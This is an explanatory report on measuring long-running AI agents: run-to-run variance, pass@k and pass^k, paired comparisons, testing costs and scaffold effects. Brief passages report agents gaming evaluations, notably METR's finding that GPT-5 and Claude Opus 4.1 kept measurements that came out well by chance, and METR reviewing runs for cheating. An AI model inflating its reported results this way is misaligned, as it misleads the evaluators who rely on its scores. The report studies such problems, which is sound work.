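| GPT-6 Astra, 50 desktop tasks | Mixed results on two tasks | 0.008 |

Running Astra a second time on each of these tasks would have added almost no information. But the tasks took Astra only about six batches of actions each, so this may not hold for work that takes hours. Before choosing the number of runs, a tester can run every task twice and count how often the two results differ.

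### What pass@k and pass^k measure

Repeated runs can also show how consistently an agent succeeds, which an average score can't. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task, because a customer service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. A second language model played the customer and worded the request differently in each run, as real customers would. On the 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of runs, but its chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task was below 25%.

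A tester doesn't need to run a task in separate batches of k to estimate these measures. Suppose the agent has made n runs at a task and c of them succeeded. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

For example, suppose three of five runs succeeded and k is 2. The five runs form ten pairs. Both runs succeeded in three of the pairs and both failed in one, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. The tester repeats this for every task and averages the results.

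Milletarì and Kundu show that the shortcut of squaring the observed pass rate instead (0.6², or 36%) gives too high a pass^2 on average, because it effectively counts some runs twice. For the same reason, the shortcut makes pass@k too low. Applying it to the average score across tasks produces a much larger error. DeepSWE-preview, in the scaffold used to train it, had a pass@1 of 34.4%. If its chance were the same on every task, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 would be 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues found 52.9% and 15.5%. The figures differ because some tasks are easy for the agent and many are nearly impossible.

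The 34.4% applies to a customer who accepts the first result. The 52.9% applies only to a customer who can recognise a good attempt among the five, since picking one at random would succeed just 34.4% of the time. The 15.5% matters for a job that recurs every week without supervision. Five runs would produce a mixture of successes and failures on about 37% of tasks, the difference between 52.9% and 15.5%.

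Newer and stronger agents still have large gaps between the two measures. In *E-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make changes in product software, the leading model, Kimi-K3, had a pass@3 of 87.62% and a pass^3 of 58.82%. GPT-5.5 had 82.97% and 57.59%. Kimi-K3 leads by 4.7 points if one success in three attempts is enough, but by only 1.2 points if all three must succeed.

The measures can also show what has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on business tasks. The training raised its average pass rate by 4 to 15 points in all five scenarios. But pass@5 did not differ significantly, and at k = 20 the two versions were almost indistinguishable. The trained model solved much the same tasks as before, but more consistently. A customer who runs each task once would notice the improvement, while one who already makes 20 attempts and checks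 them all would gain very little.

### Reliability on longer tasks and in newer models

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks of varying length in software, web research and document processing, with three runs per task in each of two scaffolds. In the simpler scaffold, average pass@1 fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

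Performance on short tasks was a poor guide to performance on long ones. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks and 34.3% of the longest, while Llama 3.3 70B passed 74.7% and 54.5%. The drop also depended on the kind of work. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document tasks fell from 0.74 to 0.71.

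The fall in pass@1 shows that the longer tasks were harder, not that agents were less consistent on them. The same fall could come from more tasks that an agent always fails or from more tasks that it sometimes fails. Khanal and colleagues also report that variance grew by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.6 on longer tasks for the four strongest models, and shrank for the weakest. But they measured variance across tasks, and we can learn very little from it about how results vary between runs. Most of the change follows from the average pass rates. MiniMax M2.5 passed 93.9% of the shorter tasks and 83.2% of the longer ones. Between those rates, the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), rises from 0.057 to 0.140, a factor of 2.4, compared with the reported 2.6.

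Each run was also limited to 120,000 input tokens, so some agents may have failed because they ran out. Runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench average 9.8 million tokens. Interrupted tests can instead inflate pass rates, by up to 15% in a smaller trial where three free models reached their daily usage limits after finishing the short tasks but before starting the long ones.

How consistently a research agent succeeds may depend on the kind of improvement it finds. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve published machine-learning methods, with four runs on each of six problems. Gains from better engineering, such as a stronger underlying model, appeared in all or nearly all runs. Gains that depended on a new insight varied more. The sample is small, but an agent could plausibly repeat a known technique more easily than a discovery.

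In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times per task on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 other customer service tasks because of errors. Their reliability score combines consistency between runs, robustness to faults and rephrased instructions, and whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over time, accuracy rose far more than reliability, which improved moderately on the customer service tasks and barely at all on the assistant tasks.

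Part of this contrast comes from how the score defines consistency. Rabanser and colleagues score each task as (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Averaged over tasks, this equals 1 − 4W. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from perfect consistency to none, although it has become more useful. This definition may also help explain why smaller models often scored at least as well on consistency as larger ones, since weak models reliably fail hard tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models know more ways to approach a task.

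The definition is reasonable for separating consistency from ability, but the slow rise doesn't mean that a customer's chance of getting five correct results in a row has barely changed. Pass^5 would measure that chance directly. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and they note that using temperature 0 may have made agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. The team behind Princeton University's *HAL*, a public leaderboard of agents, has stopped adding new models while it concentrates on measuring reliability.

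### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt the same tasks, as in *DeltaScience*, the difficulty they share mostly cancels out. The tester subtracts one agent's pass rate from the other's on each task and averages the differences, which is called a paired comparison. Two sources of error remain. One agent's true advantage differs from task to task, and both agents' results vary between runs. If D is the variance of the true advantage across tasks, and each of M tasks gets N runs by each agent,

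variance of the average difference = (D + (W₁ + W₂)/N)/M

The formula is like the one for a single agent's score, with D replacing the between-task variance. D is usually much smaller than that variance, but the run-to-run part is larger because both agents contribute to it. Extra runs therefore remove a larger share of the error than they do for a single score.

Suppose one agent has a true average advantage of 10 points over another, and that advantage varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.25, so D is 0.0625. Each agent has a within-task variance of 0.083. With 30 tasks and six runs per agent on each task, the variance of the measured gap is (0.0625 + 0.0277)/30, or 0.0030, and the standard error is 5.5 points. The measured gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 10.8 points, to be significant at the 5% level, so a 10-point gap would fall just short after 360 runs.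 A test of this size would detect the advantage only about 45% of the time.

The table shows how many tasks are needed for 80% power. The last column assumes that each agent gets its own random set of tasks and that the between-task variance is 0.167, as in the earlier GPT-5 example.

| Runs per task by each agent | Tasks, if both agents attempt the same ones | Total runs in the paired test | Tasks per agent, if they attempt different ones |
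|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 360 | 393 |
| 2 | 115 | 460 | 328 |
| 6 | 71 | 852 | 284 |
| Unlimited | 50 | Unlimited | 262 |

In the paired test, running each task six times instead of once reduces the number of tasks needed by 61%. If each agent gets different tasks, the reduction is only 28%. Running each task once still takes the fewest runs in total. The 360 runs in the failed test of 30 tasks would have been enough if the tester had spread them over 180 tasks. Repeating tasks makes sense when new ones are hard to get, as they are for METR.

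With one run per task, a simpler test uses only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. If the agents are equally good, each of these tasks is equally likely to favour either agent. Five such tasks would all favour the same agent by chance 6.3% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. The agents' results must therefore differ on at least six tasks before the difference can be significant at the 5% level.

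Small tests often miss real differences between agents. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that with 60 tasks, an agent that newly solved 5% of the tasks and lost none would show a significant improvement only 7.9% of the time. Detecting that improvement with 80% power would take 157 tasks, and more if the agent also lost some. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares scaffolds on 45 hard tasks and finds that, given how often its runs disagree, power would be only 62% even if every disagreement favoured the same scaffold, so no difference of any size could reach 80%. With 447 tasks, the same test can detect a difference of 5.2 points.

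One of *ReFold*'s configurations shows why the paired test has to be this strict. It solved 17 of 50 tasks (34%) on its first run and 25 (50%) on its second. If the two scores had come from different agents, many readers would have believed the second agent was better. The second run gained 13 tasks and lost 5, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 10% of the time, so the paired test correctly finds no significant difference.

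Pairing can also establish a difference that seems too small to detect from the separate scores. On Milletarì and Kundu's 98 retail tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 64.0% before training and 67.9% after, with a standard error of about 4 points on each score. The published standard error of the 3.9-point difference is only 0.8 points. Run-to-run variation alone would produce a standard error of that size with 20 runs per task, so the published figure seems to apply only to those 98 tasks. But the pass rate rose on 45 tasks and fell on 16. If training had no effect on retail tasks in general, a split that uneven would happen less than once in a thousand tests.

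Variation in the advantage from task to task also limits what we can learn from Bjarnason and colleagues' nine repeats. If the true advantage again has a standard deviation of 0.25 across tasks, the standard error with 500 tasks is at least 1.1 points, however many times the agents repeat them. Even with unlimited runs, a test on 500 tasks would detect a general advantage of 2 points only 43% of the time, and 80% power would take over 1,200 tasks. The advantage may vary less between two versions of the same agent, in which case fewer tasks would be needed.

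OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 4.2 points above the previous model. Using the same illustrative figures, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points if each model attempted each task once, so the gain would be barely significant. OpenAI has the task-by-task results and could report the actual standard error.

### Reporting the best of many attempts

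These calculations assume that the tester chose the two agents before seeing any results. Developers usually try many prompts, scaffolds and settings, and report the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, because the top-scoring version probably benefited from luck.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% over ten repeats in its training scaffold, and its best repeat scored 37.0%. A developer who had made a meaningless change to the prompt before each repeat could have picked the best result and reported a 2.6-point improvement over the average.

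On average, the best of ten equal configurations scores about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Scores on small suites have larger standard deviations, so the overestimate is larger too. With 30 tasks, one run each and a within-task variance of 0.083, the standard deviation is 5.3 points, and the best of ten equal configurations would look about 8 points better than it is. Six runs per task would reduce this overestimate to about 3 points.

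A developer can remove this luck by running the winning configuration again and reporting only the new runs. The new score may still overstate performance on other tasks, because the configuration may have won by suiting the ones it was tested on. Testing it on tasks that weren't used to choose it solves both problems.

If there are no spare tasks, the tester can set a stricter standard for significance. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) makes 78 comparisons between pairs of configurations. With a 5% risk of error in each, about four would look significant even if all the configurations were equal. It therefore divides the 5% by 78 for its strictest comparison, which raises the multiplier in the power calculation from 2.80 to 4.26. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of the multiplier, so detecting the illustrative 10-point advantage would take 416 tasks with one run each,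 instead of 180.

Reporting the best run is legitimate when the question is whether an agent can do something at all. *Automating ML for Science* judges agents this way because a scientist needs a new idea only once. It warns against using its results to rank agents. Readers still need to know the number of attempts, as they do for the day-long runs in companies' launch posts.

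## What does the testing cost, and can it be made cheaper?

Testers of long-running agents pay to build the tasks, time people on them, run the agents, and grade and check the results. Published figures mostly cover running the agents. For a new suite of long tasks, building and timing can cost far more than that, so the cheapest adequate test depends on whether suitable tasks already exist. Cheaper tests are possible, but most of them only rank agents and don't measure how often each one succeeds.

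### Building tasks and timing people

Researchers at Tencent and several universities generated 120 candidate tasks for *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* and kept 46. Most tasks needed a broken project for the agent to repair, scripts to generate its files, a correct solution and a hidden scoring program. The researchers set the difficulty by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on the tasks repeatedly, for up to 90 minutes at a time, and adjusting the tasks until they were hard but solvable. A run by that model costs about $6, so the team was paying for runs before the test began. Agents can't yet take over much of this work. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found no use for the tests that models designed.

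The cost of timing people is easier to estimate. According to Lee, METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Only successful attempts count, so if half of them failed (an illustrative rate), each usable measurement would cost at least $16,000.

Wages alone don't explain why so many of METR's times are estimates, though. METR (2026) relied on estimates for 26 tasks in its January suite, each between eight and about 30 hours long. Paying people to attempt each task once would cost between $10,400 and $39,000 in total. METR could probably afford that, but it would also have to find qualified people with several free days.

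More timing would also add little precision. Even perfectly accurate times would narrow METR's intervals by only about 12%, on ErnestScribbler's figures. Better times would help more by removing the upward bias in the best agents' time horizons, which Barry put at about 30%. A tester who only wants to know which of two agents is better can skip timing, because only time horizons depend on it.

### Running the agents

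The best-documented testing cost is for HAL, Princeton's public leaderboard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run, with one run per task. The prices date from September 2025, for models including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and are no longer current. The runs were also short, averaging about 115,000 tokens.

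Runs on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* use about 85 times as many tokens and cost $10.79 on average, at list prices from June 2026. The table shows five of its 17 models. A task counts as solved if the agent earns at least 95% of the available credit.

| Model | Tokens per run | Cost per run | Tasks solved, of 46 | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 8.9 million | $10.95 | 13 | $39 |
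| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3 million | $21.14 | 7 | $139 |
| MiniMax M3 | 20.2 million | $6.13 | 3 | $94 |
| Hy3 | 25.3 million | $3.62 | 1 | $167 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.9 million | $25.77 | 1 | $1,185 |

Hy3 has the cheapest runs even though it uses the most tokens, because its price per token is much lower. But Grok 4.5 is much cheaper per solved task. Actual bills may be lower than these estimates, which assume full price for all the text a model reads. An agent rereads its own history at every step, and some providers charge less for text the model has already read.

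Costs vary widely even on a single benchmark. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found that one task in HAL's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost between $0.08 and $32, depending on the model and scaffold. Spending more doesn't reliably improve the score. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, one of HAL's agents cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%.

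Tokens are a small part of the cost when the task needs powerful computers. In July 2026, METR (2026) had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers compete publicly. The agents had continuous access to four machines with high-end graphics chips. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives the spending limit as $10,000 per run. The agents' experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even free tokens would have reduced the cost of those runs by less than a third.

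METR doesn't publish the cost of its time-horizon tests. A thousand runs would cost about $11,000 at the average cost per run in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, but this is only a rough guide to METR's costs because its tasks range from seconds to 30 hours. Ord asked METR for its cost data and learned that METR aims to show a model's best performance regardless of cost, so the data wouldn't show the cheapest way to get the same result.

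All these totals grow if each agent attempts each task several times. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight runs per task would raise HAL's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The estimate comes from the EvalEval Coalition, which collects test results in a shared format. The extra runs would measure consistency well, but with the illustrative mix of results used earlier for GPT-5, they would narrow each confidence interval by only 16%. Spreading the same number of runs over eight times as many tasks would narrow it by 65%.

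### Grading and checking

Staff work adds to the cost of the runs. METR makes roughly 1,000 runs with each model, six per task. These could in theory finish in a day, but testing takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. During the main test, they often restart runs because the software breaks or tasks need repair. Afterwards, they check whether the model had enough tokens and review suspicious runs for cheating.

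METR doesn't say what it costs to have people read the runs, but it is expensive. If a reviewer earns $50 an hour and needs half an hour per run (illustrative figures), reading all 1,000 would cost $25,000, more than twice the rough estimate for the runs themselves. If two people review only the 5% of runs that a program flags, the cost falls to $2,500, but they won't see any cheating that the program fails to flag.

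Finding faults late can waste money already spent on runs. Kapoor and colleagues found through automated log analysis that one of HAL's customer-service scaffolds had leaked test data to the agent, and they had to discard a significant number of runs they had already paid for. Hugging Face reports that on two of HAL's benchmarks, faults in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs. A pilot on a few tasks, like METR's practice set, can catch some of these problems before evaluators pay for the full test.

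Grading is almost free when a program can check the result, as on *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*. It costs more when a language model has to judge the work. On PaperBench, in which agents reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, a run with OpenAI's o1 cost about $400 per paper and grading with the cheaper o3-mini added $66. Using o1 as the judge would have cost about $830, twice as much as the run. (Both are older models, so these prices are historical too.)

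### The cost in time

Long runs also tie up computers and staff. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, has 134 open-ended tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and other areas. Five models made three 12-hour attempts at each task, for a total of 24,120 hours. Longer runs and side experiments brought the total to about 38,000 hours, or more than four years of continuous running.

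Even ByteDance, a large company, lacked the resources to run the longer tests in full. It ran 28-hour tests on 80 tasks with four models, but 72-hour tests on only 18 tasks with two models. Repeating the full design at 72 hours would have taken about 145,000 hours. Long runs are also more exposed to outages. GPT-5.4's service became less available in the second half of the experiment, and some published results come from fewer than three valid runs.

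*EdgeBench* doesn't give a price. At *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*'s average of about $7.30 an hour, a 12-hour run would cost $87 and the 38,000 hours about $277,000. At GPT-5.5's rate, a 12-hour run would cost $207. These conversions are rough because an agent uses few tokens while it waits hours for a program to finish. People would cost more. The team's records show that experts need an average of 57.2 hours per task, so paying one person $50 an hour to do every task once would cost about $383,000.

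### A budget for comparing two agents

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference between two agents, a tester needs 180 tasks if each agent attempts every task once, or 71 if each agent attempts every task six times. These figures use the previous section's illustrative variances. The table uses illustrative prices of $100 per run, close to the estimate for 12 hours, and $2,000 to build each new task.

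| Runs per task by each agent | Tasks | Total runs | Cost if the tasks exist | Cost if the tester builds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 360 | $36,000 | $396,000 |
| 2 | 115 | 460 | $46,000 | $276,000 |
| 4 | 82 | 656 | $65,600 | $229,600 |
| 6 | 71 | 852 | $85,200 | $227,200 |
| 10 | 63 | 1,260 | $126,000 | $252,000 |

If the tasks exist, one run at each is cheapest. If the tester has to build them, six runs are cheapest, though four cost almost the same. The general rule comes from minimising the total cost. If a task costs T and one run by both agents costs R, the cheapest number of runs per task is

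√[(W₁ + W₂)/D × T/R]

where W₁ and W₂ are the two agents' within-task variances and D is the variance of the true advantage across tasks. With T at $2,000 and R at $200, this gives 5.2.

The answer changes again if the tester reuses the tasks. If the tasks serve ten comparisons of this kind, each comparison's share of the building cost is $200 per task. Two runs per task are then cheapest, at $69,000 per comparison, against $99,400 for six. METR has used its suite on dozens of models, so if it could get more tasks, on cost alone it should prefer them and do fewer than six runs of each. A builder can't spread the cost over an unlimited number of comparisons, because tasks stop being useful once agents learn to solve them all or developers train on them.

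### Keeping only the informative tasks

Researchers have cut the cost of running question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. In one case, they replaced the 14,000 questions of the MMLU exam with 100 and could still estimate a model's score to within about two points. Such large cuts are possible because the full benchmarks have thousands of questions, many of them redundant. Agent suites typically have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so there is much less to remove.

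Ndzomga tested a rule on eight agent benchmarks that kept only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. Tasks that every agent passes or every agent fails don't help distinguish between agents. The information in a pass-or-fail result is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so a tester needs about five runs of the easier task to learn as much about an agent's ability as from one run of the harder one.

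The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the benchmarks. If every task costs the same, this makes testing 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper, which Hugging Face rounds to between 2 and 3.5. The true saving could be larger, because the rule drops tasks that nearly every agent fails, and agents often work on those until they hit the time limit. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, 79% of unsuccessful runs hit the limit. But the rule also drops easy tasks, which are probably cheap to run.

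Reduced suites rank agents in much the same order as full suites. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.94, where 1 means an identical order, and never fell below 0.87. Random subsets of the same size did well on average, but their correlation fell as low as 0.54. Reduced suites are less reliable for predicting the full scores themselves. In Ndzomga's tests, the best selection methods explained 90% of the differences between agents in the easiest check but only 65% for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds.

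A high correlation is less reassuring for a customer choosing between two leading agents. In Ndzomga's test with unfamiliar scaffolds, about one pair of agents in ten came out in the wrong order. Most of those pairs probably had similar scores, and such pairs are the hardest for customers to choose between. The reduced suite also exaggerates differences in score. Suppose one agent solves 18 more tasks than another out of 180, a 10-point lead. If the tester removes 100 tasks on which their results were identical, the same 18-task lead becomes 22.5 points.

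The rule also has a starting cost, because Ndzomga recommends first running 5 to 15 agents on the full suite to find out which tasks are middling. In the illustrative budget, running ten agents on 180 tasks would cost $180,000. Each later agent would cost $7,900 to $12,600 less than a full test, so the tester would need to run 15 to 23 more agents to recover the money, unless they wanted the first ten results anyway. The selection goes out of date when a much stronger model arrives and passes most of the middling tasks. The rule also requires enough middling tasks. SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four among its 65 tasks, and the rankings from those four were poor.

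A statistical model of task difficulty can, in principle, preserve scores as well as rankings. A tester could use difficulty estimates like those Nguyen and Fithian made for METR's tasks to give a new agent mostly tasks near the limit of its ability. The tester could then estimate that ability from the results and calculate the score the agent would have got on the full suite.

This works only if tasks that are hard for one agent are also hard for others, which often seems not to be the case in Ndzomga's data. On the eight benchmarks, the average correlation between agents' results on different tasks was between 0.03 and 0.30, so success at one task is a weak predictor of success at another. Most of these benchmarks had only one run per task, and the resulting noise lowers the correlations. The predicted score would be wrong for an agent with unusual strengths, such as Claude Opus 4.6 with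 its skill at optimisation problems.

### Stopping early and giving partial credit

*EdgeBench* tested whether the first part of a run can predict the rest. It scores each run from 0 to 100 by the best result so far. Averaged over all 134 tasks, the scores closely followed the curve

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β)

where t is running time, Smax is the score the curve eventually approaches, tmid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β is how sharply the score rises. When the team fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the average score up to hour 12 to within about a point for every model. A tester who stopped all runs at that time would save 46% of the running time and keep both ranking and level.

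The prediction works only for averages over many tasks, because progress on a single task often stalls for hours and then jumps. The fit improves steadily as the number of tasks grows from 1 to 134, so a small suite can't save time this way. The prediction also requires tasks with graded scores, because a pass-or-fail test gives no partial scores to fit a curve to before the run passes.

Stopping even earlier may preserve the ranking. The five *EdgeBench* models were in the same order after two hours as after twelve, although their two-hour scores were only about 70% to 76% of their final ones. But GPT-5.4's lead over GLM-5.1 shrank from 3.7 points to 1.9 between those two times. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), which ran 49 of the *EdgeBench* tasks, the order changed. A single agent led at first, while teams of agents were still recruiting members and planning. The best team overtook it after about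 24 minutes, though the final differences were small.

Several short runs are also a poor substitute for one long run. *EdgeBench* gave Claude Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. The continuous run could build on its earlier work, which is the ability a test of long tasks is meant to measure.

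A tester can also save money by stopping the whole test once one agent is clearly ahead, rather than shortening runs. To do this, the tester has to set a stricter significance threshold for each check in advance. Otherwise, checking five times as results come in and stopping at the first p-value below 5% raises the risk from 5% to about 14% that the tester will declare two equal agents different.

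Partial credit gets more information from each run. When *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* required full marks, 10 of its 17 models solved nothing and tied for last place, but their average scores with partial credit differed. METR similarly argues in its July study that graded scores reveal differences between models with fewer runs. The reduction can be large when few runs pass. If scores followed a bell curve and a better agent's scores were all slightly higher, a pass/fail test with *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*'s average pass rate of 6.4% would need almost four times as many tasks as a graded test to detect the improvement. Real scores fit a bell curve less well, and 31% of runs on that benchmark earned almost nothing.

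However, graded scores measure something different from finished tasks, and they can rank models differently. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.74. Partial credit can also separate models that finished the same number of tasks, but the difference may not be real. Among the models that solved one task each, average scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.32. If scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), each of those averages has a margin of error of about ±0.09.

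METR's July study shows a further risk with best-so-far scores. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both seemed to speed up the training program, but when METR reran their final versions, neither was faster than the original. The agents had kept whichever measurements came out well by chance. Testers who use such scores therefore have to pay to measure the final result again.

### Predicting long tasks from short ones

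Testers would save the most by measuring success only on short tasks and extending the fitted curve to longer ones. One-hour tasks are cheaper to build and run, and timing a person on one costs $50 instead of $8,000.

Suppose an agent passes 92 of 100 one-hour tasks and 97 of 100 fifteen-minute tasks. METR's logistic curve through those two points gives a 50% horizon of 26 hours. If the agent had passed one more of the fifteen-minute tasks, the horizon would be 10 hours, and if it had passed one fewer, 100 hours. Two hundred short tasks are too few to reliably estimate a horizon so much longer than the tasks themselves, even if the curve has the right shape.

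The shape of the curve is also doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and extrapolating from results in that range would make longer tasks look easier than they are. Chua found that agents do worse on subtasks inside whole projects than on the same subtasks alone. Even the ranking of models may not carry over to longer tasks. In tests by Khanal and colleagues, two models were almost level on the shortest tasks but far apart on the longest. Short tests can rule out agents that fail even simple work, but supporting a claim about long tasks requires testing on some long tasks.

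### Sharing tasks and results

Sharing tasks saves other teams the cost of building their own. ByteDance published 51 of its 134 tasks, so the *Avalon-M1* team was able to make 784 runs on 49 of them without building any. At the illustrative cost of $2,000 per task, that saved $98,000.

Task-by-task results are also valuable. In the budget for comparing two agents, a tester who already has the first agent's results on the 180 tasks has to run only the second, which halves the cost from $36,000 to $18,000. The tester would need more than the first agent's total score, because a paired comparison uses each agent's result on each task. Ndzomga could study cheaper tests only because HAL and Terminal-Bench publish results for every agent and task, which most benchmarks don't. He suggests that every leaderboard publish a simple file with one row per agent and task, which would cost almost nothing.

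With full logs of the agents' actions, others can regrade runs, look for cheating or study why agents fail. Kapoor and colleagues released all of HAL's logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens. Hugging Face argues that if each expensive test served two groups instead of one, the savings would exceed those from every method of shrinking tests combined. That seems too strong for agent benchmarks, because sharing a test between two groups halves the cost for each, and Ndzomga's rule already saves about that much. But unlike the other ways of saving money, sharing preserves agents' absolute scores as well as their rankings, because it leaves nothing out of the test.

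Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice, so shared results from last month may not apply to today's version of an agent. Publishing tasks and logs also lets developers train on them. METR keeps many of its tasks private for this reason, so outsiders who want to use those tasks must rely on METR.

### Who can afford an independent check

A small research group can afford some tests. One run at each of the 46 tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* costs about $500 with Grok 4.5 and $970 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But spending just under $1,500 on both may not be enough to show which is better. Grok solved 13 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7. If Grok also solved all seven of those tasks, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be 3%, which is statistically significant. If GPT-5.6 Sol solved even one task that Grok failed,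 the probability would rise to 7%, which is not.

Larger tests are beyond most academic budgets. Hugging Face puts one agent's full evaluation on PaperBench at about $9,500, so testing six models three times each would cost about $171,000. It warns that if only AI companies can afford reliable tests, they will also control the evidence about their own models. Some of the largest tests of long tasks already come from developers. Tencent helped make *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, which tests Tencent's own model, Hy3. Hy3 solved only one task, so there is no sign of favouritism, but customers would be safer if a group with no model in the ranking could repeat the test.

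METR, the best-known independent tester of long tasks, depends partly on the companies it tests. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens. This help lets METR run tests it might not otherwise afford and examine unreleased models, which outsiders cannot do without the company's permission. A company could make METR's work harder by withdrawing its help. METR also has limited staff time and skips some major models.

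If companies published their tasks, settings and task-by-task results, an outsider could check their scores more cheaply by rerunning a random sample. Suppose a company reports a 70% success rate when the true rate on its suite is 50%. Running the agent once on each of 40 randomly chosen tasks would cost $4,000 at $100 a run. This would have a 79% chance of exposing the exaggeration, with less than a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest company. The check would not show whether the suite represents customers' work, but it would discourage companies from publishing scores that nobody else can reproduce.

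## What besides the model can raise a score?

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If something pushes every result in the same direction, adding tasks and runs makes a wrong answer look more certain. Suppose an agent completes 40% of tasks, but the scoring program also accepts one in ten of its failures. Its expected score is 46%. With 100 tasks, the margin is about ±10 points and the interval will usually include the true rate, but with 2,400 tasks, the margin is ±2 points and the interval will almost always exclude it.

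An agent's score can be too high because of the software and machines around the model, the way the test is scored, or answers the agent has already seen or can look up. A comparison between agents is still fair if an error raises every agent's score equally, but most of these errors raise some agents' scores more than others.

### The scaffold

*AgencyBench* compared its own scaffold with Anthropic's and OpenAI's on ten of its 32 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8 in the suite's scaffold and 71.3 in Anthropic's. GPT-5.2 scored 57.4 in the suite's scaffold and 58.7 in OpenAI's. So GPT-5.2 leads if both models use the suite's scaffold, but Opus 4.5 leads if each uses its maker's. With only ten scenarios, a rise from zero to full marks on two of them would account for almost all of Opus 4.5's gain. Scores for other companies' models also varied with the scaffold. GLM-4.6 gained 10.6 points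 in Anthropic's, while Kimi K2 lost 12.8 in OpenAI's.

Scores changed more on CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard first tested Opus 4.5 in its own general scaffold, CORE-Agent, and reported 42%. An outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, then ran the model in Anthropic's Claude Code, where it scored 78%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that this score rose to 95% after the team corrected its grading. The older Opus 4.1, however, scored almost ten points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. The team suspects that Anthropic tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions hinder stronger models.

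*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) later repaired the suite and tested more combinations on the new version's 39 tasks.

| Suite | Model | Testers' scaffold | Maker's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgencyBench, 10 scenarios | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 |
| AgencyBench, 10 scenarios | GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| CORE-Bench, before corrections | Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
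| CORE-Bench, repaired | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| CORE-Bench, repaired | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% |
| CORE-Bench, repaired | GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% |

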